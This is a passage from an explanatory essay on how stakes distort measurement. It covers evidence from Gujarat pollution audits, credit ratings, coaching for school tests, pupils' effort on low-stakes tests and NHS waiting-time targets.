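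In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each auditor, the researchers averaged the differences between the audit readings and the repeat readings across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the auditors as a group gained nothing from the change. An auditor could earn more only by matching the repeat readings better than other auditors did, which is a stake in accuracy. (Economists design similar payments for people who make forecasts.)

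Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or using the results to judge them. They could then compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

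### What the auditors reported

The table shows the results for the last season of the experiment. The first two rows cover all the pollutants and are calculated from the study's regression estimates. The last two cover only particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, and count readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
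| Within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| Particulates just under the limit, old system | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| Particulates just under the limit, new system | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reporting of this kind by about 80 percent. Some continued, since auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit.

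Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered below the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements did not. Of the repeat measurements, 59 percent exceeded the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

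A better objection is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the repeat visits were a surprise. Some of the 29 points may therefore reflect plants that cut their pollution for a day instead of auditors who lied. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that plants did it more under the new system, where they could no longer rely on the auditor to report a false reading. If so, the experiment understates how much more honest the auditors became. It also seems unlikely that so many plants could have adjusted their equipment to pollute just under the limit.

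The repeat measurements also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Clean plants had no reason to bribe auditors to make them look worse, so the auditors probably saved money by not taking samples and wrote down a safe figure just under the limit. Readings invented this way could overstate a plant's pollution as well as understate it.

Some of the most convincing evidence comes from the audit firms that worked under both systems. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants under the new system. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Higher pay cannot explain the difference by making firms more careful in general, because it would have improved their work under the old system too. These firms' reported readings for organic waste in water differed by about 27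 milligrams per litre between the two systems, when the legal limit was 30. Comparing their readings directly with the repeat measurements gives a less certain estimate, because there were far fewer such pairs.

### What the plants did

The experiment removed the auditor's stake in a low reading, but the plant still had one because high readings could lead to a fine, closure or the loss of its electricity and water. About a tenth of the plants had had their utilities cut off in the year before the study. Once a plant could no longer buy a low reading from its auditor, it could get one only by polluting less.

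About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a common unit for how widely readings vary) lower than at plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

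The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The Board's records suggest this was because only very dirty plants were likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit.

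The size of the reduction depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue against capping because these plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

A parallel experiment tested the more obvious remedy, using retired Board staff to raise the number of official inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to 3ie by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, gives preliminary results showing that these plants received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The report's explanation is that an inspection was still several steps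 away from a sanction.

About 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. A plant that can't influence its auditor may therefore still be able to avoid the audit. Under the old system, the plants that submitted no audit seem to have included some of the dirtiest.

### The year in which accuracy paid

Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which helps separate its effect from that of the rest of the reform. Over the first year, auditors reported gradually less pollution at plants under the new system. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the trend. There was no similar jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus probably made reports more accurate, beyond any effect of the flat fee and the checks.

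This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors would get the bonus. All the auditors under the new system got it at the same time, so anything else that changed for them that January could also have caused the jump. At least two other things did change. The researchers explained the bonus by applying the formula to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors learned how accurate they had been and that someone was tracking their accuracy. The researchers also reassigned auditors to plants at the start of each year.

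The new allocation matters because reported pollution fell during the second year as well, although less steeply. Duflo and colleagues attribute the decline to plants cleaning up, which fits the lower emissions they found later. But reported pollution would also fall if auditors began each year strict and became more lenient as they got to know the plant. In that case, assigning new auditors would have produced some of the jump even without the bonus. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the researchers had no repeat measurements from the old system in the first year.

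Some tentative evidence also suggests that the checks improved accuracy by themselves. When the researchers started to repeat measurements at plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at other plants under that system, presumably because they realised their work there could be checked too. Their pay at those plants had not changed, and they still depended on the plants' goodwill for work.

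### Flat pay without checks

The researchers introduced random assignment, a higher flat fee and repeat measurements together, and the sample was too small to test each separately, so the experiment doesn't prove that auditors tell the truth once they have no stake in the result. The first year comes closest to a test of flat pay, since every auditor received 45,000 rupees regardless of accuracy, and reports of pollution were higher from the beginning. But auditors knew about the checks and may have expected the Board to drop anyone who did badly, so they probably had a stake in an accurate reading, even though they had none in a low one.

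Duflo and colleagues doubt that the flat fee would have achieved much by itself. They estimate that visiting the plant and taking samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees a year, or roughly 8,700 per visit. An auditor on a flat fee who stays at home and invents the figures keeps that money. A pollution reading is therefore cheaper to fake than to take, unlike the step counter in the small model, where manipulation takes effort and honesty takes no extra effort. Even an auditor with no stake in the reading will prefer to invent it, unless conscience or the fear of being caught offsets the savings.

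If a repeat measurement always exposes an invented reading, an auditor who skips a visit saves 8,700 rupees but has a one-in-five chance of being caught. Measuring honestly is then the better choice if being caught would cost the auditor more than about 43,000 rupees, slightly less than the fee for one plant. An auditor who might lose certification, and with it all future work, has much more than that at risk.

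The same calculation applies to *side payments*, the bribes that a plant can still offer after the regulator takes away its right to choose and pay the auditor. Without checks, an auditor with no scruples would accept any bribe. If being caught would cost the auditor 200,000 rupees in future income, the expected loss from a false report is 40,000 rupees per visit. The auditor saves the cost of measuring, but the plant must still offer more than 31,000 rupees, which is more than plants paid for a whole year's audit under the old system.

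Each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable, and occasional checks might not outweigh it. If the regulator assigned auditors at random but let the price fall to 24,000 rupees, an honest auditor would lose money. A higher fee without checks would give auditors more money to keep or share with the plant. On this last point, Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

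The high fee may have helped when combined with the checks, since an auditor with a well-paid job has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues think this effect was probably limited, because the experiment was due to end after two years and the cost of measurements took up most or all of many auditors' extra pay.

### Gujarat after the experiment

The Board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's agreement and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and according to J-PAL, neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. The plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie found that in 2019 the Board still had not introduced the on-site repeat measurements, and officials were reviewing the reports instead. A former official said the Board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the others for later.

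For several years, Gujarat had a system close to the one the experiment could not test, with random assignment and a fixed fee but no random repeat measurements. Nobody has evaluated it as carefully as the original reform. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 as part of a wider review of air pollution in the state. *Other important issues*, a chapter of that review, records that the pollution auditors' readings of chimney gases did not match those from the Board's inspections or from automatic monitors.

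The chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they are not evidence that auditors were favouring the plants. Readings taken on different days can also differ for good reasons. Some of the other findings look more like carelessness. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the total quantity of pollutants a plant released into the air, and five of those were wrong because the auditors had not converted the units. In every case the auditors had measured noise only during the day, although the night limits are different. The Board had not raised these problems with them. These findings are roughly what one would expect from people with no reason to distort a report and little reason to take care over it, but 26 reports with no comparison group can't establish the cause.

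Gujarat has also been relying less on auditors' visits. Many plants now have devices that send live readings of particulate emissions to the regulator. In Surat, the Board used these readings to run a market in emission permits, and plants in the market polluted 20 to 30 percent less than plants under the ordinary rules. Because every unit of pollution now has a price, these plants have a larger stake in their readings than before, so the market depends on readings that are hard to fake.

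India has adopted part of the Gujarat model nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for a new profession of registered environmental auditors. The rules call for random assignment, forbid auditors to accept gifts or commissions from the plants, and allow the government to ban auditors who falsify data. They also refer to audits that a plant's owner assigns, and it isn't clear how these fit with random assignment. The rules leave the fees, and who pays them, to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create, although the Gujarat experiment measured its effects.

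Much will therefore depend on the agency that supervises the auditors. The government gave that job to the National Productivity Council, a public body, for five years from March 2026. The council can monitor auditors' performance, which could include repeat measurements if it decides to pay for them. A former head of Bihar's pollution board told Mongabay India that even accurate reports will change little unless regulators act on them. Nearly half of the approved posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025.

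The Board did not trust the reports under the old system. If regulators come to trust them, plants will have more reason to offer bribes. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people who repeat the measurements might collude with the auditors they are supposed to check.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have much the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that compare raters with different stakes. In one, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Bond issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between the two ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods would not obviously explain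 why the gap varied in this way.

Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency that both assessed complex securities made from bundles of debt. One team was closer to the business of winning clients, and the other monitored ratings after the agency had issued them. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the size of the teams' disagreement helped predict later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same firm, so accuracy may depend on how close a person is to the client as well as on who pays the firm.

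Neither study assigned raters at random, so the evidence is weaker than in Gujarat. An investor-paid agency may also have a stake in its ratings. Investors who already hold a bond would generally prefer it to keep a high rating, while those considering buying it would prefer an accurate one.

Reforms in the United States have mostly left clients to hire their own auditors and raters. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay for ratings up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a bad rating, but the agency may still hope for the next contract. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

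Random assignment might also be harder to arrange for company accounts than for pollution. A new pollution auditor can sample waste water on the first day, but a new financial auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors could stay with an assigned client for more than a year. Companies would then have new auditors learning their books less often, but each auditor and client would also have more time to start colluding.

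## School tests without consequences for teachers or pupils

The score on a school test depends partly on the teacher, who decides how much of the year to spend on the subject and how much on practising for the test, and partly on the pupil, who decides how hard to work on the day. Either may have a stake in the result. In Texas in the 1990s, scores on the state test affected teachers' evaluations, and pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school. Neither group had anything to gain from the national test of the same subjects.

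The goal in both cases is for pupils to learn the subject, so score gains from good teaching are legitimate. *Coaching* is practice that raises scores on a particular test without improving pupils' knowledge of the subject. Some teachers cheat outright, but coaching is probably more common, and it is harder to forbid because it looks much like teaching.

### Why comparable tests are easy to coach for

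Governments usually want school tests to show whether pupils are learning more than they did a few years ago and to give schools a reason to teach well. The economist Derek Neal argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives* (2013) that one test cannot serve both purposes. He traces the problem to the methods that make scores comparable from year to year.

Suppose fifth-graders in Chicago get 60 percent of the questions right on a mathematics test in 2011, and the next year's fifth-graders get 65 percent right on a completely new one. The second group may know more mathematics, or the second test may be easier, and the scores alone don't show which. To compare the two years, the test designers need to know how difficult at least some of the 2012 questions are, so other pupils must already have answered those questions. The designers therefore repeat some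 of the previous year's questions or try out new ones in advance. In many modern systems, at least 20 percent of the questions on a test also appeared the year before. A standard textbook on test design recommends that the repeated questions be a miniature version of the whole test. The resemblance makes the comparison more accurate, but it also makes last year's paper more useful for drilling.

Teachers can benefit from knowing what the questions look like, even if they never see an old one. Test designers usually use *item response theory*, a statistical method which assumes that a stronger pupil has a better chance than a weaker one on every question, and that the order of difficulty of the questions is the same for every pupil. Designers try questions out and tend to keep the ones that fit these assumptions. Once they find a format that works, they have good reason to write more questions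 like it. The tests then resemble each other from year to year, and pupils can learn techniques that work only for that kind of question.

When nothing depends on the scores, a teacher who only wants to know what the class has understood has no reason to drill it on old papers, because drilling would make the scores less informative. In the small model, repeated questions and familiar formats reduce k, the cost of manipulation, but a low k does no harm when there is no stake (b = 0). Once there is a stake, coaching usually takes time away from teaching, because the school day has a fixed length.

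Neal's most striking example is the American exam for certified public accountants, in which the candidates themselves have the stake. Between 2005 and 2010, the pass rate for the exam's regulation section rose from just over 40 percent to over 50 percent, although the section's content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the institute that runs the exam changed the computer format without significantly changing the section's content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. It partly recovered the following year.

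The institute maintained that the standard was constant and that a higher pass rate meant better-prepared candidates. Neal thinks it unlikely that accounting courses improved that quickly and then suddenly got worse. A simpler explanation is that exam-preparation companies had learned to coach for the old format and needed time to learn the new one. One exam without a comparison group can't prove this, but it is hard to find another explanation for both the rise and the fall.

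Coaching of this kind need not worry the institute. If the best accountants are at least as good as others at learning exam technique, the exam still picks the right people, and the candidates do the preparing themselves. A school system, by contrast, attaches consequences to scores to change how teachers teach. If teachers respond by spending lessons on exam technique, the policy has damaged the teaching it was meant to improve, and pupils lose lesson time every year.

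### Testing the same subject with and without a stake

If teachers coach pupils for a test that has consequences for teachers, scores should rise faster on that test than on another test of the same subject. Neal cites studies from places including Chicago, Kentucky and North Carolina in which scores on two such tests diverged after one began to have consequences for educators.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, examined gains on the state test so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". They compared these gains with Texan pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Their scores on NAEP rose by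 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, which was close to the national trend. Smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-graders' reading scores by about 0.25, which is less than the Texan gains on the state test but about twice those on NAEP.

Black pupils were also catching up with white pupils on the state test, but on NAEP the gap in fourth-grade reading grew slightly and reached a full standard deviation by 1998, about twice the gap on the state test. Teachers in low-scoring schools, which often had many poor and minority pupils, reported more test preparation than teachers elsewhere. If those schools coached more, the gap in state test scores would close even if the gap in what pupils knew did not. The state test was also easy enough for some pupils to reach the top of the scale, which would have narrowed the gap without any coaching. But that ceiling would also have limited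 the gains in scores, so it can't explain why they were so large.

Some of the improvement was real. Texan fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than scores nationwide. The gain on the state test was again much larger, but comparing the two gains is less reliable for mathematics than for reading, because Texas did not fully introduce its testing programme until 1994 and the two sets of scores cover different years.

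Texas published its test questions after each round and wrote new ones for the next, so memorising old answers would not have helped much. The new questions were still very similar in format, wording and content, and some schools hired outside contractors to prepare teachers or pupils. Klein and colleagues could not establish what caused the difference between the tests, but they consider such narrow preparation a plausible explanation. If that explanation is correct, it supports Neal's point that a predictable format is enough to make coaching worthwhile.

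They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.) But the correlation between schools' averages on the state mathematics test and the additional mathematics test was only 0.02. Among individual pupils it was 0.46. So the state test was of some use for identifying which pupils were better at mathematics, but almost useless for identifying which schools were better at it. This pattern could arise if schools differed greatly in how much they coached.

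Klein and colleagues were reluctant, probably rightly, to generalise from 20 schools that they had not chosen to be representative. In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence used data on all eligible pupils in the state's public schools and found moderate to high correlations between the state test and another test, for both pupils and schools. This is good evidence that the state test ranked schools better than the small study implied. It is weaker evidence that the gains were real, because coaching that added ten points to every school's average would leave the correlations unchanged.

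A randomised trial in western Kenya avoids some of these difficulties. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes how a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. For two years, the charity rewarded the schools that did best or improved most on the district exams for grades 4 to 8. The prizes ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43 percent of a teacher's monthly salary. Twenty-four schools won prizes. Pupils in all 100 schools also took separate exams, written by the charity, that had no effect on the prizes.

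Scores rose on the district exams, but the estimated gains on the charity's exams were small and could have been due to chance. Pupils also improved more on multiple-choice questions, the format of almost all the district exams, than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which the charity used in some of its exams. This suggests they had learned how to handle multiple choice, for example by guessing instead of leaving a question blank.

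The rule for absent pupils had the largest effect. The charity wanted to discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, so in most subjects it gave a score of 15 to anyone who missed the exam. A pupil who sat the exam and guessed every answer could expect about 25, so getting an absent pupil to sit it would raise that pupil's contribution to the school's result by as much as ten points. About two-thirds of the improvement in schools' scores under the prize formula came from higher exam attendance, while the dropout rate did not change.

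Glewwe and colleagues also found that teachers in the comparison schools were absent about 20 percent of the time. Their pay depended mostly on education and experience, and the authorities found it difficult to dismiss them, so their stake in the results was weak. The prizes did not improve teachers' attendance, and pupils did not report getting more homework, although three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more. Teachers did hold more exam preparation sessions. The gains on the prize formula did not last after the programme ended.

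Kenyan teachers on flat pay missed a good deal of work, as the small model predicts for agents with little intrinsic motivation. But the reward mostly increased the wrong kind of effort. Teachers could raise the measure by adding a few preparation sessions and getting more pupils to take the exam, which was presumably easier than coming to school every day.

Neal cautions that the two tests in such comparisons never cover exactly the same content. A faster rise on the test with stakes therefore does not prove coaching. Texan teachers might have taught reading skills that were in the state's curriculum but not covered by NAEP. In Kenya, random assignment rules out the possibility that better schools chose to join the programme, but the exams still differed. The charity's exams were easier than the district exams, and in the second year they consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions.

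Differences in what the tests cover seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in results. Klein and colleagues ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. In Kenya, the evidence on attendance, homework and preparation sessions suggests coaching even without a comparison of exams. Pupils may also have tried harder on the test that had consequences. Klein and colleagues argue that low effort on NAEP should be about the same every year and so should not affect the size of the gains. That seems reasonable for NAEP, but pressure on pupils to do well on the state test may have grown over the same years.

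### One test for trends and another for pay

Neal proposes two separate testing systems. The first measures whether pupils' achievement is changing, using a test with repeated questions and a stable format, and has no consequences for teachers. The second determines teachers' rewards and uses new questions in varied formats every year. Its scores can't be compared across years, but they don't need to be, because the rewards depend only on how pupils rank against others who took the same test.

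Many university lecturers write a completely different exam each year. Students collect old papers, so reusing questions would encourage them to memorise a few answers. New questions give them more reason to study the whole subject, but the lecturer can't easily tell whether this year's class is better than the last, and usually grades on a curve instead.

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, show how to base teachers' pay on such ranks. Under their scheme, the authorities group each pupil with others who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds. At the end of the year, they rank the pupils within each group and pay each teacher a bonus proportional to the average rank of that teacher's pupils.

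Suppose a teacher has four pupils, each compared with a group of pupils from many schools who started the year at the same level. By the end of the year, the four have done better than 70, 55, 40 and 75 percent of their groups, an average of 60. At $50 for each point of that average, the teacher receives $3,000. Helping the weakest pupil overtake another 10 percent of the group raises the teacher's pay as much as doing the same for the strongest, and there is no pass mark to give the teacher a reason to favour pupils near it. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to give every pupil the amount of effort that is best for society.

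The average rank across all teachers stays the same whatever happens to the scores, so an easier test doesn't increase the total bonus. (The accuracy bonus for auditors in Gujarat had the same property.) Ranks also remove an opportunity for manipulation by officials, who may have their own stake in good results. In slides for a World Bank symposium, *Information Economics and Education Policy* (2013), Neal illustrates manipulation with figures from Illinois, where the share of eighth-graders who met the state's mathematics standard jumped from 54 to 78 percent in a single year. Teaching rarely improves that fast, so a lower standard is a more plausible explanation. If pay depends only on ranks, changing the standard doesn't affect pay.

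Competition between teachers can discourage them from helping each other. The Kenyan charity rewarded whole schools partly to avoid giving teachers a reason to undermine each other's work. Comparing pupils with those at other schools would reduce this problem, since teachers would seldom be competing with colleagues at their own school.

A more serious limitation is that ranks don't prevent coaching. If the questions are predictable, a teacher can move pupils up the ranking by drilling them, and other teachers will have to drill theirs to keep up. The scheme therefore depends on tests that are hard to prepare for except by learning the subject. A large bank of questions would help only if the questions varied enough. If designers kept only those that met the usual statistical requirements, schools and preparation companies would soon work out what the questions had in common.

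Unpredictable tests measure individual pupils less reliably, but this may matter little for teachers' pay because the errors partly cancel out across a class. If chance typically moves one pupil's rank by 20 points, it moves the average of 25 pupils by only about 4, provided the errors are independent. Neal acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a test can reward real mastery and still rank pupils reliably enough. Even an ideal test would miss much of what parents want from a school, including children's social and emotional development. Neal would supplement it with classroom observation and inspections, and rank schools on those too, so that evaluators could not rate every school above average.

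The test for trends is easier to design, since NAEP already has most of the necessary features. Outsiders choose which schools take part, and trained staff give the test instead of the pupils' own teachers. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and there are no scores for individual pupils, schools or districts. A teacher could coach a class for NAEP, but nobody would see the result. This protects the test from indirect stakes as well as direct ones, because principals and newspapers have no scores they could use to judge a teacher.

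### Pupils who have no reason to try

The same design leaves pupils with no reason to do well on NAEP except their own interest or pride. They are like a pollution auditor on a flat fee, who has to work to get an accurate reading but can produce a careless one with almost no effort. Effort during the test doesn't fit easily into either category of the small model, because it neither teaches the pupil anything nor fakes anything. It makes the score a better guide to what the pupil already knows.

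Suppose two pupils could each answer 16 of 25 questions correctly, but one works through the whole test while the other loses interest after 15 questions. The first scores 16 and the second about 10. The second pupil looks much weaker, although nobody has coached or cheated. If that pupil were just as bored the following year, comparing the two years' scores could still measure the pupil's progress reasonably well. But comparing the two pupils would be misleading in both years, as would comparing countries whose pupils differ in how hard they try.

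It is hard to tell without an experiment whether pupils who leave questions blank or answer very quickly are not trying or do not know the answers. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, separated these explanations by paying some pupils for correct answers. The experiment took place in two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai, and used questions from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), an international test of 15-year-olds. Shanghai ranked first in mathematics on the 2012 PISA, and the United States ranked 36th.

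The tenth-graders had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions. Just before the test, each pupil in the paid group received an envelope with $25, or a comparable amount in Chinese currency, and learned that they would lose $1 for every question they got wrong or left blank. Because they had not known about the money in advance, it could affect only how hard they worked during the test, not how much they studied for it.

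The unpaid American pupils answered 10.2 questions correctly on average, and payment raised this by about 1.3 to 1.6 questions, depending on the analysis. In Shanghai, the unpaid pupils averaged 20.5, and payment made no clear difference. In the first round there, the researchers tested only 280 pupils and assigned whole classes to be paid or unpaid, which made a modest effect hard to detect. They repeated the Shanghai experiment in 2018, this time assigning pupils individually. The final numbers were 447 American pupils and 656 in Shanghai, according to the trial's public registration (Gneezy, 2018).

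A working paper of the same name (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) reports that unpaid American pupils left many more questions blank towards the end of the test, although wrong answers carried no penalty. In the second half, payment raised the share of questions that pupils attempted by about 10 percentage points and the share they answered correctly by about 8. The proportion of attempted questions that they got right also rose, by about 4 points, so they were not just guessing more.

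The money raised scores most among pupils whose expected scores were close to the American average. Pupils far below it also attempted more questions, but their scores hardly changed, presumably because they didn't know the mathematics. So pupils can score low on a test without stakes because they don't try or because they don't know the material, and extra motivation on the day will help only with the first.

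The Shanghai result doesn't quite fit the small model, in which honest effort is b + t, so a reward adds the same amount however motivated someone already is. To explain why payment had so little effect in Shanghai, the model needs a limit on effort. If the limit is 1, a reward of 0.2 changes nothing for a pupil with t = 1 but raises the effort of a pupil with t = 0.7 to 0.9. Gneezy and colleagues interpret the results in roughly this way, as a difference in pupils' intrinsic motivation to do well on the test. The test might also have been too easy to show improvement in Shanghai, but the highest-scoring school there gained the most in the first round, and one would expect it to gain the least if pupils had run out of questions to get right.

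A lack of effort explains only part of the difference between the two groups. The unpaid pupils in Shanghai answered about ten more questions correctly than the unpaid Americans, and the payment closed roughly a seventh of that gap. The schools were not nationally representative, so this fraction doesn't apply to the two countries as a whole. The experiment also doesn't measure how much motivation affects pupils' learning during the year, which may matter far more than their effort in a 25-minute test.

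Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same effect on PISA would raise American mathematics scores by 22 to 24 points, enough to move the country from 36th place to about 19th in 2012. The estimate indicates how sensitive the rankings are to effort, but it assumes that only the Americans would try harder. Pupils in some of the countries they overtook might also have done better with $25 at stake. PISA results show a pattern similar to the experiment's, since American pupils were about 6 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when it came at the end of the test instead of the beginning.

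Differences in effort can also distort comparisons within a country. In the working paper, payment raised American boys' scores by 1.76 questions and girls' by 1.01, which suggests that a test without stakes might understate boys' ability relative to girls'. But results for such small groups are easy to overinterpret. The same paper's estimate of a 1.13-question gain for boys in Shanghai fell to almost nothing with the larger sample.

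Other experiments also suggest that rewards can raise scores, including one that paid American twelfth-graders for answers on NAEP's reading test. The rewards don't have to be money. *Grades and Rank*, a randomised study of more than a thousand Swedish sixth-graders, found higher scores when pupils expected a symbolic reward or a grade based on their rank. The usual A-to-F grades, based on fixed criteria, did not raise scores.

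Effort may matter less on other kinds of test. *Is trying harder enough?* examined intelligence tests and concluded that it is not. Much of the earlier evidence came from asking people about their effort after the test. People who have just done badly may say they weren't really trying, which makes effort seem more important than it was. Measuring effort before the test avoids this problem. The payment experiments also avoid it because they don't rely on pupils' reports of their own effort, so the disagreement may reflect differences between the tests. A pupil who gives up halfway through a timed mathematics test loses marks however able they are.

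Making the results count for pupils would encourage them to try, but it would also give them a reason to prepare for that particular test, as the accountancy candidates did. The American pupils couldn't prepare because they learned about the money only minutes before they started. If the payment became a regular part of the test, pupils would find out about it beforehand. A testing agency could instead pay a small random sample of pupils without warning and compare their scores with everyone else's. The difference would give a rough estimate of how much low effort lowers the average, while most pupils and all the teachers would still have no stake in the result.

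## Hospital targets and school league tables in England and Wales

Teachers have no stake in a test like NAEP partly because nobody publishes results for individual schools. Publishing results can create a stake even when nobody's pay depends on them, and some of the best evidence of how strong that stake can be comes from the United Kingdom. Until 1999 the government in London set health policy for all four UK countries. It then handed responsibility for health services to new administrations in Scotland, Wales and, for some of the time, Northern Ireland. The Welsh administration also took over responsibility for schools. The countries went on collecting similar figures but attached different consequences to them.

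### Star ratings and managers' jobs

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, and those who need non-emergency hospital treatment join a waiting list. In 2000 the English government announced that the longest permitted wait for admission would fall in stages from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also rated each hospital organisation from zero to three stars every year. According to *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, but a small set of "key targets", mainly about waiting times, mattered most.

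A bad rating could end a chief executive's career. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that after the first ratings, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* devoted two pages to the bosses of the worst-rated hospitals. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Hospitals with three stars received public praise, less supervision and permission to keep some of their surpluses.

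Scotland and Wales had waiting-time targets too, but no star ratings. Scotland kept its guarantee that, with exceptions, nobody would wait more than 12 months, and did not publish waiting times for individual hospitals. Reviews in both countries recorded a perception that the system rewarded failure, which in Scotland meant giving extra money to health boards that performed badly.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

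*Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared waiting times in England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004. It subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, a method called *difference-in-differences*. This removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

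The table, based on the study's regression estimates, shows the percentage of patients on the waiting list who had waited six months or more. The last column averages the effect over the four years from 2000–01, so it is smaller than the difference by the final year.

| Source of data | England, 1997–98 | England, 2003–04 | Scotland, 1997–98 | Scotland, 2003–04 | Estimated effect of the English regime |
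|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published lists | 28.3 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 10.6 | −6.1 points |
| Lists including patients Scotland left out | 28.3 | 15.5 | 26.3 | 26.0 | −9.3 points |
| Records of admitted patients | 27.1 | 18.4 | 16.0 | 17.6 | −6.6 points |

The published Scottish lists left out patients with a special code, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose treatment had low priority. In December 2002 they made up 28 percent of the roughly 109,000 people waiting. Leaving them out made it appear that almost nobody in Scotland had waited more than a year, when more than a tenth of patients had. Propper and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for omitting them was to hide the long waits. The government had promised that there would be no long list, although Scottish hospital managers had little to fear from one.

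Until 2003, staff did not have to record how long most of these patients had been waiting. Some of the apparent rise in their waits may therefore reflect careless record-keeping, a common problem when the figures have no consequences for the people recording them.

The records of admitted patients are the most useful check because neither government used them to judge hospitals. They serve the same purpose as NAEP did in Texas, but here the estimated improvement was about the same in these records as in the published lists. This is good evidence that patients really did get into hospital sooner.

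The two sources still differ on the longest waits. By 2003–04 the published lists showed almost nobody in England waiting a year or more, but the admission records imply that about 3 percent of patients had. This is probably because the published figures generally reset a patient's waiting time to zero when they turned down a date, and excluded time when they were unavailable. The admission records are incomplete too, because they omit patients who left the list without treatment, about 15 percent of those who left in England.

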